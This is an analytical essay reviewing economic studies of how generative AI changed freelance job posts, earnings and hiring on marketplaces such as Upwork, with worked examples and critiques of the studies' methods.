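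Other writers judged the trained writers' work to be better than the prompted models' output, but ordinary readers did not prefer it. This difference matters for pay, because a client buying blog posts for ordinary readers has no obvious reason to pay for quality that only other writers notice. A mistake in a contract, however, may matter later even if the exporter can't see it.

### When AI widens the gap

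In the studies where AI levelled performance, it either supplied expertise that weaker users lacked or did tasks it was reliably good at, according to *Verified, not generated*. In the studies where it did harm or widened gaps, users had to decide for themselves which AI output to accept.

In a second part of the BCG experiment, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave the other 373 consultants a case designed to mislead GPT-4. A spreadsheet suggested one answer, but details in some interview notes changed it. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants got it right, compared with 70.6% of those using GPT-4 and 60% of those who also got a short introduction to prompting. Yet graders who didn't know the right answer found the AI users' recommendations more persuasive, including the wrong ones. This was a single case built around a 2023 model's weakness, and a newer model might read the notes correctly, but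 it does show that even specialists can trust AI too much.

In Kenya, stronger and weaker performers differed in judgement. Otis and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, offered small business owners a GPT-4 assistant that gave advice. It had no clear effect on average revenue or profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse than they would have without it, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have gained more than 15%.

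Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. The weaker group more often followed generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or spending more on advertising, which could cost them money without solving the underlying problem. The 640 participants ran businesses such as farms, restaurants and clothing shops, according to Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers works. Freelancers also run small businesses. If struggling freelancers ask a chatbot how to win more jobs and get the same advice, AI could encourage price cuts even where it doesn't improve their work, though the experiment in Kenya didn't test this.

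Good judgement about AI may not come from being a specialist, either. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) had people teach themselves a technical subject with or without a language model. Skill at questioning the model and checking its answers predicted who gained, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People who lacked that skill gained little or even did worse with the model. A generalist with this skill might therefore outperform a specialist without it, at least on material that is new to both.

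Hypothetical figures for the exporter's contract show how the gap between the two freelancers can widen or narrow as AI improves. Suppose the specialist working alone avoids a serious mistake 95% of the time and the generalist 80%. Both then switch to checking an AI draft. The specialist fixes 90% of the AI's mistakes and the generalist 10%, and neither adds mistakes to a correct draft.

| | Specialist gets it right | Generalist gets it right | Specialist is worth the extra $650 if a mistake costs more than |
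|---|---|---|---|
| Neither uses AI | 95% | 80% | $4,300 |
| AI draft is right 60% of the time | 96% | 64% | $2,000 |
| AI draft is right 95% of the time | 99.5% | 95.5% | $16,000 |

With the weaker AI, the generalist does worse than before, as the struggling Kenyan businesses did, so more clients have reason to hire the specialist. With the better AI, the gap nearly closes, and only clients with a lot at stake should pay the difference. A specialist could gain from one generation of AI and lose from the next, as Autor and Thompson's theory also predicts. In the last row, the generalist still makes nine times as many mistakes as the specialist, but mistakes are so rare that most clients won't care. This assumes clients know the odds, but in practice they would have to guess.

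### Is the generalist still needed?

The better AI in this example also hurts the generalist. The AI's draft alone is right 95% of the time. Paying the generalist $250 raises that to 95.5%, which is worthwhile only if a mistake would cost more than $50,000. A client with that much at stake should hire the specialist, so the generalist has to justify the $250 in some other way, such as by saving the client time.

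*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests how well AI agents can complete freelance projects on their own. It gives them real projects that clients had paid for and measures how often their work is at least as good as the human professional's. When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that figure is a poor guide to what AI can do now.

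Most of the experiments with human workers also used older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they probably understate what a generalist can now deliver and may overstate how much of it the generalist contributes. When AI's success rate was 2.5%, a client who wanted finished work had to hire somebody. As that rate rises, it makes sense to try AI first on more projects, since the client loses little from a failed attempt if they can tell that it failed.

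Where the AI fails, a generalist could still help by spotting and fixing the mistakes. But the technology specialists at IG and the weaker businesses in Kenya struggled with this kind of judgement. The index doesn't show how much a generalist adds, because it has no people working with AI. An experiment that gave the same projects to AI alone, to generalists with AI and to specialists with AI would distinguish much more clearly between AI replacing freelancers and generalists using AI to undercut specialists.

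A client who tries the AI first also has to judge the result. Asking the AI to judge it is risky, because language models tend to favour their own output. Specialists are probably safest with clients who have high standards and can see for themselves when work falls short.

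## Studies of job posts, contracts and earnings since ChatGPT

Researchers have used the marketplaces' records to study whether clients have changed whom they hire, which experiments on the quality of generalists' work with AI can't show. Job posts show how much work clients want done, while contracts and earnings show which freelancers get it. Posts are especially useful for detecting whether AI is replacing freelancers, because clients who want a cheaper freelancer still have to post the job.

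### Fewer job posts

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, studied 1.39 million job posts from July 2021 to July 2023 on a large, unnamed marketplace. They grouped the posts by the skills clients asked for and compared work that ChatGPT could plausibly do (writing, engineering, and software and web development) with work they considered more manual (data entry, audio and video). Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts in the first group had fallen 21% relative to the second. After image generators such as Midjourney came out, posts for graphic design and 3D modelling fell 17% relative to the same manual work.

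Data entry is an odd member of the comparison group, since AI can also help with copying information into spreadsheets. Posts for it fell about as much as posts for engineering did. The averages in the working paper allow a rough recalculation with different comparison groups:

| Change in posts relative to: | Data entry, audio and video (as published) | Data entry only | Audio and video only |
|---|---|---|---|
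| Writing | −30% | −22% | −34% |
| Software and web development | −21% | −11% | −25% |
| Engineering | −10% | 0% | −16% |

If AI also reduced demand for data entry, the last column is the best guide and the published figures are too low. If data entry fell because the whole market was slowing, the middle column may be closer to the truth, and the effect on software is only half as large. Writing lost many posts in either case. Demirci and colleagues also found that posts fell more for the kinds of work that people often searched for on Google together with "ChatGPT", so a general slowdown is less likely to be the whole explanation.

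As few as a quarter of the posts in these data led to a hire, so a 21% fall in posts doesn't necessarily mean 21% fewer contracts. Some of the clients who stopped posting may only have been curious about prices and now ask a chatbot instead. The study excludes translation, because tools like Google Translate had already affected it, and legal work, because some of it requires a licence.

Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, did include translation. They took more than 3 million posts from another unnamed marketplace, from January 2021 to September 2023, and sorted them into 116 clusters of related skills. With help from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, they labelled 12 clusters as substitutable, meaning that AI can do the work, and 59 as complementary, meaning that AI helps the person doing it. The other 45, which they considered unaffected, were the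 comparison group.

Posts in the substitutable clusters fell 25% relative to the unaffected ones. Posts for translation between Western European languages fell 23%, and posts for writing "About Us" pages fell 59%. The absolute number of posts in the substitutable clusters fell only 7%, so most of the 25% reflects growth elsewhere on the marketplace that writers and translators missed. The complementary clusters showed no clear change overall, although posts for building AI chatbots nearly tripled and posts for machine learning rose 24%.

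One weakness is that the researchers labelled the clusters after ChatGPT's release, when they already knew from other studies that writing work had suffered. When their labels differed from GPT-4o's, they used their own. With only 12 substitutable clusters, a few debatable labels could change the result noticeably.

Clients on this marketplace also specify the level of experience they want, from an inexperienced freelancer hired "cheaply" to an experienced one who costs more. Posts for novices fell in the complementary clusters, and in the substitutable clusters the decline differed little between levels of experience. Teutloff and colleagues suggest that clients' own junior employees may now use AI to do what novice freelancers used to do. These results are mild evidence against undercutting, which should shift demand toward cheaper freelancers. The evidence is only mild because novices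 can still win jobs advertised for someone more experienced.

### How rates can fall without undercutting

A drop in job posts can lower rates by itself. Suppose ten equally good translators each have time for one job a week. The first won't work for less than $300, the second for less than $350, and so on up to $750 for the tenth. If clients have ten jobs a week, the rate has to be at least $750 for all of them to get done. Now suppose clients start using chatbots for three of those jobs. The rate falls below $650, because anything higher would attract an eighth translator to bid for the seven remaining jobs. Those who still have work earn at least $100 less per job, even though no new translators have joined the market and clients haven't accepted lower quality to save money.

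The three translators who leave are those with the best outside options, who in a real market may well be the most skilled. The records would then show falling rates, specialists leaving and contracts going to cheaper freelancers, all of which would also result from undercutting. Studies that find less work per freelancer therefore cannot prove undercutting, even if they also find that rates fell.

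Several studies find more competition for each job. The published version of *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025) adds that the remaining posts in automation-prone work were more complex and better paid. Bids per post rose 8.6%, the number of required skills 2.2% and clients' budgets 5.7%, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*. With 21% fewer posts, the same total number of bids would have meant about 27% more bids per post. Many freelancers must therefore have stopped bidding or become choosier, which would have reduced the downward pressure on rates.

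The higher budgets are weak evidence that freelancers earned more, since clients may have stopped posting their simplest and cheapest jobs. A budget is also only the client's offer before bids come in, and more bidders may push the final price further below it.

*"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses every post, bid and transaction from one large marketplace between September 2021 and August 2023 to compare kinds of work that are more and less exposed to language models. In the more exposed work, demand for freelancers and the supply of them both fell, but demand fell further, so each job attracted more bids. The number of bids per job may slightly exaggerate the crowding, because AI makes proposals quicker to write, so the same freelancer can bid on more jobs.

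### Who lost contracts and earnings

In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) followed about 80,000 individual freelancers on Upwork, rather than job posts, between January 2022 and April 2023. After ChatGPT's release, freelancers who offered writing, editing and proofreading got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less than freelancers in less affected occupations. Designers and artists had almost identical declines in jobs (2.1%) and earnings (5.2%) after the release of the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney. These tools came out at a different time from ChatGPT and affected different people, so coincidence is a less likely explanation for both declines.

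The 2% loss, far smaller than the 30% fall in writing posts, is probably an underestimate. Freelancers in the sample started a job only once every two or three months on average, so most months had no new work. To include those months, Hui and colleagues used a formula similar to a logarithm, but its results don't translate neatly into percentages when most of the values are zero. In their other estimates, a writer's chance of starting any job in a given month fell by about a tenth, and writers who did find work got 4.7% fewer jobs. Together, these figures imply about 14% fewer jobs.

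Like Siddiq and Zhang's sample, this one leaves out freelancers who had already closed their accounts. If the freelancers who lost the most were also the most likely to leave, the true losses were larger than estimated.

Hui and colleagues measured freelancers' quality in several ways, including past earnings, client feedback, hourly rates and the level of skill that earlier jobs had required. Most surprisingly, better freelancers were not protected from losing work on any of these measures, and on several they seemed to lose more. Many of these differences were not statistically significant, however, and some may exist only because freelancers who had hardly any work before ChatGPT had little to lose.

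Undercutting could explain the pattern. The better freelancers charged more per job and did not cut their prices significantly, so clients may have switched to cheaper freelancers who could now do similar work. Clients may also have given the top freelancers' jobs to AI, if those jobs happened to suit it. The data contain no job posts or information about who used AI, so Hui and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart. They also could not separate a fall in demand from freelancers' own decisions to work less.

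In a later Brookings article, *Is generative AI a job killer?*, the same researchers put more weight on skill compression and suggest that AI may also narrow the spread of earnings. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the article does not test it and relies on the same study. The researchers also state firmly that top freelancers lost more, whereas in the original paper they called the evidence suggestive.

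The losses did not extend to every kind of exposed work. *AI and Jobs: Has the Inflection Point Arrived?* (Qiao, Rui and Xiong, 2023) found that translators lost both work and earnings after ChatGPT's release, while web developers gained both. The web developers' gains seem to contradict the fall in software posts that Demirci and colleagues found, but the two findings could both be true if the missing posts were mostly for small jobs, or for jobs that would never have led to a hire. The studies also group work differently, and web development is only one part of software.

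### Newcomers and changes of field

A translator with fewer jobs can look for work in another field, and AI may make that easier. Liu and colleagues found that the supply of freelancers fell less in programming than in other work exposed to AI, and that differences in demand did not explain this. They attribute the smaller drop to freelancers already on the marketplace moving into programming. Most of those who moved had high ratings and had earned a lot per bid, and they ended up better off. Their gains may partly reflect who chose to move, since people who expect to do badly at programming have little reason to try it.

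The new competitors a programmer faces are successful specialists from other fields, not necessarily low-priced generalists. This resembles the IG experiment, in which AI helped some outsiders much more than others. Movement between fields also complicates comparisons between kinds of work. If displaced writers move into a field that researchers treat as unaffected, competition rises there too, and the difference between the two groups understates AI's effect.

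Yiu, Seamans and Raj studied 312,143 freelancers on another large marketplace and found a pattern closer to undercutting, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Total contracts and earnings stayed steady after ChatGPT's release. In software development and data analysis, where demand held up fairly well, many more freelancers began to bid, particularly from other countries. Raj suggests that AI may have helped them overcome a language barrier or a lack of formal training. Established freelancers in these fields then shifted some of their bidding from jobs worth more than $1,000 to lower-paying ones. The shift was especially strong among those whose previous jobs had required more skill.

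Demand in the field had held up, so falling demand can't easily explain why specialists would look for lower-paid jobs there. More competition from less specialized newcomers could explain it. But technology companies were laying off many employees at around the same time, which may also have brought skilled programmers onto the marketplace. Establishing undercutting would also require evidence that clients hired the newcomers in place of the specialists, and bids show only where freelancers looked for work.

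The same study found that established freelancers sent 51% to 62% fewer bids after ChatGPT's release. Some of that decline would have happened anyway, because any group of active freelancers tends to bid less over time as many of them find regular jobs or lose interest.

Language offers another way to look for newcomers catching up. Wong (2025), in *Levelling the playing field*, describes a study by Cao and Li, who compared native and non-native English speakers on Upwork from January 2022 to October 2023. If ChatGPT can fix someone's English, it should help the second group more. To test whether ChatGPT deserved the credit, Cao and Li repeated the analysis as if it had come out a year earlier:

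| Non-native speakers' gain relative to native speakers | After ChatGPT's actual release | After an imaginary release one year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Number of jobs | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Earnings per job | 4.0% | 2.2% |
| Total earnings | 5.5% | 3.2% |

The imaginary release of ChatGPT should have had no effect, but it appears to have had one, so non-native speakers were probably already catching up with native speakers. The real release may have added only about two percentage points to their earnings and almost nothing to their number of jobs. They also won contracts with larger budgets and gained more clients in rich countries. This looks more like the removal of a disadvantage than a price war, although native speakers may lose work in either case.

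### Jobs that involve AI

AI has also created work for freelancers, and this work tends to have larger budgets. On Freelancer.com, Zhu and colleagues found that 1.7% of posts after ChatGPT's release mentioned generative AI. The typical minimum budget for these posts was 1.42 times that of other posts. They attracted 1.88 times as many bids, and freelancers asked for 1.67 times as much.

However, the comparison does not adjust for the kind of work, and 69% of the AI-related posts were in IT and software, which may pay more with or without AI. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026), a report by OpenAI and Upwork, compares posts in the same subcategory and month, and still finds that fixed-price budgets are about 52% higher for AI-related posts. This gap has therefore lasted beyond the first years after ChatGPT, and higher pay for software work doesn't fully explain it. It is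 less clear whether freelancers earn more per hour. AI-related posts list slightly more tasks and combine them in less usual ways, so some clients may be buying bigger projects.

In the early data, far too few jobs required ChatGPT skills to make up for the jobs that disappeared. Demirci and colleagues collected only 903 such posts, according to The Decoder, and 82% of them were in software and web development, where many displaced writers would struggle to qualify. On Freelancer.com, about half of the posts that mentioned ChatGPT were for building it into software. Another 27% were for using it to produce content that people would otherwise write. Writers can move into that work more easily, but it may also reduce the demand for other writers.

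### Did the money go to AI companies?

Marketplace records don't show what clients do instead of posting a job, but companies' payments can give a better idea. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses data from Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, on firms that had paid for freelancers through marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr in early 2022. The marketplaces' share of these firms' total spending fell from 0.66% at the end of 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share that went to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that used the marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later.

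These totals alone can't show that AI replaced freelancers. The AI companies' share rose more than five times as much as the marketplaces' share fell, so most of the new spending must have come from somewhere else. Stevens therefore compared firms by how much they had relied on marketplaces before ChatGPT. The most reliant firms cut the marketplaces' share of their spending by 15 percentage points more than the least reliant firms did, and raised AI's share by 0.8 points more. Stevens estimates that the most reliant firms spent an extra 3 cents on AI for each dollar they cut from freelance spending, while the next most reliant group spent an extra 30 cents.

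Ramp's *AI's first substitution* presents the lower figure as a roughly 25-fold cost saving. That would be right only if the AI did all the work the freelancers used to do. The firms may also have finished their projects, hired employees or started paying the same freelancers directly.

The way the firms are grouped makes this problem worse. Freelance work often comes in one-off projects, so a firm that spent heavily in the second quarter of 2022 may have been paying for a single project, such as a website redesign. Its spending would then have dropped even without ChatGPT. Stevens acknowledges that the firms that relied most on marketplaces had spent significantly more on them in late 2021, so their spending was already falling before ChatGPT. The later decline was much larger and lasted longer, which suggests that it had another cause as well, but part of the estimated effect is probably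 not due to AI.

Undercutting would also reduce a firm's spending on marketplaces. If the exporter replaces the $900 translator with the $250 generalist, it spends $650 less on Upwork and nothing more on AI, because the generalist pays for the chatbot. A shift to cheaper freelancers who use AI would therefore produce a low ratio of AI spending to freelance savings. It can't explain why some firms' marketplace spending fell to zero, unless they found the cheaper freelancers elsewhere. Those firms more plausibly replaced freelancers with AI or had projects that came to an ordinary end.

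### Newer data

The main estimates of lost posts, contracts and earnings come from data that end between April and October 2023. Clients then had access to GPT-4 at best, and many were only beginning to try it. The figures from Freelancer.com end in April 2024. All these data are good evidence of how the market first reacted to ChatGPT, but not of how much freelance work AI replaces now.

Newer data suggest that the decline continued. In Stevens's data, spending on marketplaces was shrinking by the third quarter of 2024 and still shrinking a year later. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that recent studies using surveys, payment records and administrative data have found a larger fall in demand for novices than the early marketplace studies did. Siddiq and Zhang found that AI's effects on whom clients choose were largest towards the end of their Upwork data, which run to March 2026. None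 of these sources repeats the earlier comparisons of job posts, so the 21% and 25% estimates have no direct update.

The early gains are at least as likely to be out of date as the early losses. Qiao, Rui and Xiong argue that better AI helps workers up to a point and hurts them beyond it. They compared the effects of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found that some kinds of work gained with both models, some lost with both, and some gained with GPT-3.5 but lost with GPT-4. They reported none that went from losing to gaining. A later model may have passed that point for the web developers who earned more in 2023.

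## Whether clients now hire cheaper freelancers over better qualified ones

A translator who lost contracts after 2022 may have lost them to a chatbot or to a cheaper rival, and totals of job posts and earnings don't show which. A more direct test is to look at who wins the remaining contracts, and whether clients have moved towards cheap freelancers faster in work that AI can do. Cheap freelancers were available on these marketplaces long before ChatGPT, so it also helps to know why some clients didn't hire them then.

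### Price competition before AI

*Reining in the global freelance labor force* (Beerepoot and Lambregts, 2017) reports that in 2012, bidders on oDesk, a forerunner of Upwork, could see how many rivals had bid and at what price. Jobs paying $4 in total or $0.50 an hour were quite common, and some newcomers accepted such rates just to earn a first rating. An earlier study of oDesk by the same researchers, *Competition in online job marketplaces* (2015), found that pay in Western and developing countries was converging and that skills and experience hardly raised pay.

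AI can only destroy a skill premium if clients were already paying more for skill. Stanton and Thomas (2025), in *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms?*, studied about 170,000 hourly jobs posted on a large marketplace between January 2008 and June 2010. When clients hired someone, they chose from the cheapest tenth of bids only slightly more than a tenth of the time. In an average month, about 16,600 people applied for these jobs and clients hired only 1,100. Even so, Stanton and Thomas estimate that freelancers' rates were on average 28% above the lowest rate at which the work was still worth their while.

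Clients were partly paying for differences between freelancers. An improvement of one standard deviation in a freelancer's visible characteristics affected demand as much as a 38% change in their rate. The average client also considered only 18 applicants before deciding, so two similar freelancers often didn't compete directly. These data are old, but the 113 freelancers Stanton and Thomas surveyed in 2023 reported similar markups, of 23% to 38%.

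The two accounts are consistent if skill mostly brought freelancers more work and raised their rates less. In that case, a shrinking skill premium should change who gets hired even while posted rates hardly move.

The markup also suggests how far undercutting could push down hourly rates. If the legal translator asks $45 an hour and that is 28% above her costs, she would rather do something else than work for less than about $35. Rivals could force her rate down by a little over a fifth, but no further unless her alternatives also got worse. The price of a whole job could fall much more, because AI reduces the hours it takes.

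Very low bids are weak evidence of a price war. *Bidding for Reputation* (Cui, 2025) found that new freelancers on a large marketplace bid low at first and raised their bids once they had experience and public reviews. A marketplace that newcomers keep joining will therefore always have some very low bids, even without a price war.

### How clients learned to pay more

*Learning to Successfully Hire in Online Labor Markets* (Kokkodis and Ransbotham, 2023) analysed 238,364 hiring decisions and found that clients often began with cheaper freelancers who had weaker reputations. When the work turned out badly, they moved to more reputable freelancers who charged more. Those hires tended to go well, so the clients kept hiring freelancers like them.

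Some clients turn to specialists after a cheap freelancer does poor work, and AI could reduce the number who do. Suppose that 40 of every 100 new clients used to get poor work from their first cheap freelancer and then hired a better one. If AI reduces that number to 10, another 30 clients have no reason to look for anyone better. This could happen even if clients didn't know that freelancers use AI and had no opinion about how it affects skill.

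Clients also have to notice that the work is bad to learn from it. An exporter who receives a fluent translation of a contract will count the hire as a success, even if the liability clause is mistranslated. Hiring records would then show clients staying with cheap freelancers whether AI had closed the gap in quality or only hidden it. In both cases the shift would probably be slow, because each client has to hire a few times before forming a habit.

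### Predicting who gets hired

Siddiq and Zhang looked for such a shift on Upwork. They started with all 201,857 freelancer profiles that were searchable in March 2026 and kept the 49,610 people who had started at least one contract in 2022 and listed a type of work. These people won 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. Siddiq and Zhang counted each person's contracts in each of the 21 quarters, and just over half of these counts were zero.

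They sorted what a client can see on a profile into four blocks:

| Block | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Self-presentation | Title, description, skill tags, country |
| Credentials | Education, past employment, portfolio |
| Reputation | Earlier contracts, client feedback, badges |
| Price | Posted hourly rate |

Most of this is text, so they used an embedding model to avoid guessing in advance which words matter. The model turns each text into a list of 384 numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For example, a profile offering "contract translation" gets similar numbers to one offering "legal translation".

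For each quarter, Siddiq and Zhang then trained a statistical model to use the four blocks to predict how many contracts a freelancer would win. They tested it only on freelancers left out of its training data. It explained about a third of the variation, which is respectable for such uneven data but leaves a lot unexplained. For instance, they had no data on cover letters or on who appeared at the top of a client's search results.

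To divide each prediction among the blocks, they used Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result. A simplified example with two blocks and invented numbers shows how it works:

| What the model knows about a translator | Contracts it predicts |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so it predicts the average | 2 |
| Reputation only | 5 |
| Price only | 1 |
| Both | 3 |

Adding reputation to the model raises the predicted number of contracts from 2 to 5 if it is added first, and from 1 to 3 if it is added after price. Reputation's Shapley value is the average of these two increases, +2.5. The same calculation for price gives −1.5. The two values sum to +1, the difference between this translator's three contracts and the average of two. Siddiq and Zhang used four blocks and ran all 16 combinations for every quarter.

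Finally, they used difference-in-differences to test whether the Shapley values changed more after ChatGPT in work with higher AI exposure. The figures compare the most exposed work, translation, with work that has an exposure of zero, such as music production:

| Change in the most exposed work relative to unexposed work | Since ChatGPT | April 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-presentation | −2.8% | −3.9% |
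| Credentials | −2.4% | −3.2% |
| Reputation | −2.9% | −3.5% |
| The three skill blocks together | −7.8% | −10.1% |
| Price | +1.1% | +1.8% |
| Contracts won | −7.0% | −9.6% |

Few freelancers are as exposed as translators, who score 0.8 against a sample average of 0.252. The method assumes that effects are proportional to exposure, so the average freelancer's figures are a little under a third of those in the table, or about −2.5% for the skill blocks since ChatGPT and less than +0.4% for price.

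### What a fall in "importance" means

Siddiq and Zhang describe these results as human capital becoming less important and price more important, and UCLA Anderson Review's *The Declining Power of Your Human Capital in the Age of AI* reports that skill measures became about 7.8% less important in predicting who got hired. Neither description is quite accurate, because a Shapley value records how far a block raises or lowers someone's predicted contracts. The 7.8% is a drop in predicted contracts that the model attributes to the skill blocks, and it could occur even if clients compared one translator with another exactly as before.

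If clients simply bought less translation, freelancers whose profiles mention translation would win fewer contracts. Because that information is in their titles, degrees and past jobs, the model would attribute the decline to the skill blocks. Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge that the overall decline follows mechanically from the fall in demand, and the skill blocks' loss and price's gain do add up to roughly the 7.0% fall in contracts. They are interested in how the decline is distributed. It is spread almost evenly over the three skill blocks, including credentials, which AI can't fake as easily as a description, while price's contribution rises.

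The even spread is weak evidence, because all three blocks probably reveal what kind of work a person does. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) also found that clients on Freelancer.com relied more on freelancers' work histories as cover letters lost value, which is hard to reconcile with clients generally losing interest in reputation.

The measured rise in the importance of price could also result from how the study models it. The main model gives price the same weight across all of Upwork in a given quarter, so it can't detect translation clients becoming more price-conscious than music clients. Suppose the average rate is $40 and a translator charges $30. In 2022, when more expensive freelancers won more contracts, the model might have subtracted 4% from its prediction for her because her rate was $10 below average. If high rates were later no longer associated with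 high demand, it might subtract only 1%. Her price value would rise by three points, and the study would count this as price becoming more important for translators. The same thing would happen in any field with below-average rates, whether or not AI played a role.

Siddiq and Zhang also found nearly the same rise with a more flexible model, which lets the weight on price differ between kinds of work, so this explanation may well be wrong or incomplete. But unlike the weights on the skill blocks, the weight on price was already drifting in exposed work before ChatGPT, though only by about a seventh of the later effect.

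### Did contracts move to cheaper freelancers?

A rise in the importance of price could mean that clients had begun to treat high rates as a sign of quality. To check, Siddiq and Zhang compared the contracts won by freelancers above and below the median posted rate. This test doesn't rely on Shapley values and is the study's best evidence on undercutting.

Before ChatGPT, the more expensive half of freelancers won more contracts than the cheaper half. Their lead then shrank across Upwork as a whole. In work exposed to AI, it shrank by an extra 3.2% over the whole period since ChatGPT (a coefficient of −0.033), which is too small to distinguish from chance. In the last four quarters the extra decline was 7.9% (−0.082), which is statistically significant. The lead of freelancers with stronger profiles over those with weaker ones also shrank more in exposed work, by an extra 6.2% over the whole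 period and 10.3% in the last year.

Cheaper freelancers in the most exposed work probably won fewer contracts, although UCLA Anderson Review reports that they won 7.9% more. The 7.9% is a change in the gap between cheaper and more expensive freelancers, and contracts in the most exposed work fell by 9.6% overall in the same year, relative to unexposed work. If freelancers in that work were split evenly between the two price groups, the figures would imply a loss of roughly 6% for the cheaper half and 13% for the more expensive half. Both cheap and expensive translators seem to have lost work, but the cheap ones lost less.

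The result for the last year is also less secure than its statistical significance suggests. The sample has almost 50,000 freelancers, but each gets an exposure score from one of only 102 kinds of work, so events unrelated to AI in a few of those could have affected the result. To test this, Siddiq and Zhang shuffled the scores among the kinds of work 2,000 times and repeated the analysis. The estimated effect on the price gap was at least as large as with the real scores in 41% of shuffles for the whole period and 12% for the last year. The figures for the gap between stronger and weaker profiles were 35% and 17%.

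They put more weight on the two results together. For the last year, only 0.5% of shuffles produced both a shift to cheaper freelancers and a drop in strong profiles' lead at least as large as those observed. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because two unrelated results that each occur by chance one time in 14 will occur together about one time in 200. The combination is still somewhat stronger evidence than either result alone, and it is in the direction the commoditisation model predicts.

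### Cheaper is not the same as less qualified

Posted rates and profile strength were almost unrelated in these data, with a correlation of 0.07, so clients who moved to cheaper freelancers did not necessarily move to ones with weaker profiles.

Profile strength isn't a direct measure of skill either, because nobody assessed the quality of the freelancers' work. Siddiq and Zhang call a profile strong if its text and ratings predicted many contracts before ChatGPT, so a data-entry worker with 500 quick jobs may rank above a patent translator with six long ones. Freelancers who were unusually busy before ChatGPT would also tend to slow down afterwards even if it had never been released. That can bias the comparison if it happens more in exposed work, where a client may need many blog posts one year and none the next.

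The study measures the number of contracts but not their size. A legal translator who used to do ten small jobs a quarter and now earns the same income from three large ones would appear to have lost most of her demand. This could explain some of the apparent losses among more expensive freelancers, particularly if clients now give small jobs to a chatbot.

### The people and prices the data leave out

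Everyone in the sample had started a contract in 2022, so the study measures only how work shifted among freelancers who were already there. It leaves out newcomers, such as a generalist who joined Upwork in 2024 with a chatbot subscription, who are the competitors specialists are supposed to fear. If a newcomer takes a contract from an established translator, the study records only the translator's loss. UCLA Anderson Review writes that work is going to cheaper, less experienced freelancers who use AI, but the study has no data on who uses AI.

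People who closed their accounts are also missing. If the specialists who lost the most gave up, their absence hides part of the shift. But Beerepoot and Lambregts report that by 2017 Upwork was suspending freelancers who lacked distinctive skills or brought in too little money. If it still does, cheap freelancers with little work are missing too, which makes the cheaper half look more successful than it was.

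The posted rates also date only from March 2026. Siddiq and Zhang defend using them by comparing them with what people actually earned on hourly contracts before ChatGPT, and the two match closely (a correlation of 0.85). A few rate changes could still matter, because the March 2026 rate decides which group a freelancer belongs to. A translator who lost clients and then cut her rate would count as a cheap freelancer losing work, which would hide a shift towards cheap freelancers. Someone who found a full-time job but left a profile up at $150 an hour would count as an expensive freelancer losing work, which would exaggerate such a shift.

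Errors in the exposure scores probably make AI's effect look smaller. Graphic design and logo design score zero, and most software development scores 0.053, because the scores count only tasks that a language model alone could greatly speed up. Demirci and colleagues had already found that design posts fell after image generators came out, though UCLA Anderson Review concludes that design jobs seem safe for now. If AI also changed hiring in design and software, the study is comparing translators with other freelancers affected by AI.

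Siddiq and Zhang can't follow individual clients, which is the hardest limitation to get around. Suppose half the clients who used to pay $900 for a legal translator now use a chatbot, while clients who pay $250 keep hiring as before. A larger share of contracts would then go to cheap freelancers, even though no client had switched from an expensive freelancer to a cheap one. Chatbots would be replacing expensive freelancers, rather than cheaper freelancers undercutting them. Following the same clients from job to job, as Kokkodis and Ransbotham did before ChatGPT, would help to show whether clients are switching to cheaper freelancers or leaving the market.

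### Did rates fall?

Demand can move towards cheaper freelancers without anyone cutting their price. Siddiq and Zhang had no history of posted rates, so their study can't show whether rates fell. They found that individual freelancers' earnings on hourly contracts were fairly stable, with an average standard deviation of $8.10 an hour, compared with $46.10 for posted rates across freelancers. Some freelancers could still have taken large cuts, since a translator whose rate dropped from $43 to $27 halfway through the period would have a standard deviation of $8. The $8.10 average also combines all kinds of work and leaves out fixed-price contracts.

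More competition should push bids down, though perhaps not by much. In the kinds of work most exposed to language models, Liu and colleagues estimate that job posts fell by 22.1% after ChatGPT's release and bids by 16.8%, which means about 7% more bids per job. Stanton and Thomas found that the same freelancer bid only 3.6% lower as the sixtieth applicant for a job than as one of the first ten. By that estimate, a 7% increase, such as from 28 bids to 30, would barely lower the amounts freelancers bid. A shortage of work across the whole market could matter more, since a freelancer with no other prospects has a reason to bid lower on every job.

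Two versions of a study on how established Upwork freelancers changed their bidding seem to conflict. The early version, which Knowledge at Wharton summarised, found that freelancers in crowded fields, especially skilled ones, turned from large jobs to smaller ones. The later version, published in *Organization Science* as *Worker Repositioning and Technological Change*, reports that freelancers more exposed to AI moved their bids towards higher-value contracts.

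The results may differ because the two versions make different comparisons. *Strategic Responses to Technological Change* (Yiu, Seamans and colleagues, 2024), the earlier version, used the previous year's data as a stand-in for what would have happened without ChatGPT. The published version compares more exposed freelancers with less exposed ones over the same months. Suppose less exposed freelancers cut the share of their bids that went to big jobs from 30% to 24%, and more exposed ones from 20% to 18%. Both shares are lower than the year before, but because the more exposed group's share fell by less, it rose relative to the other group's. The researchers may also have changed their data or measures between versions, so this is only one way to reconcile the results.

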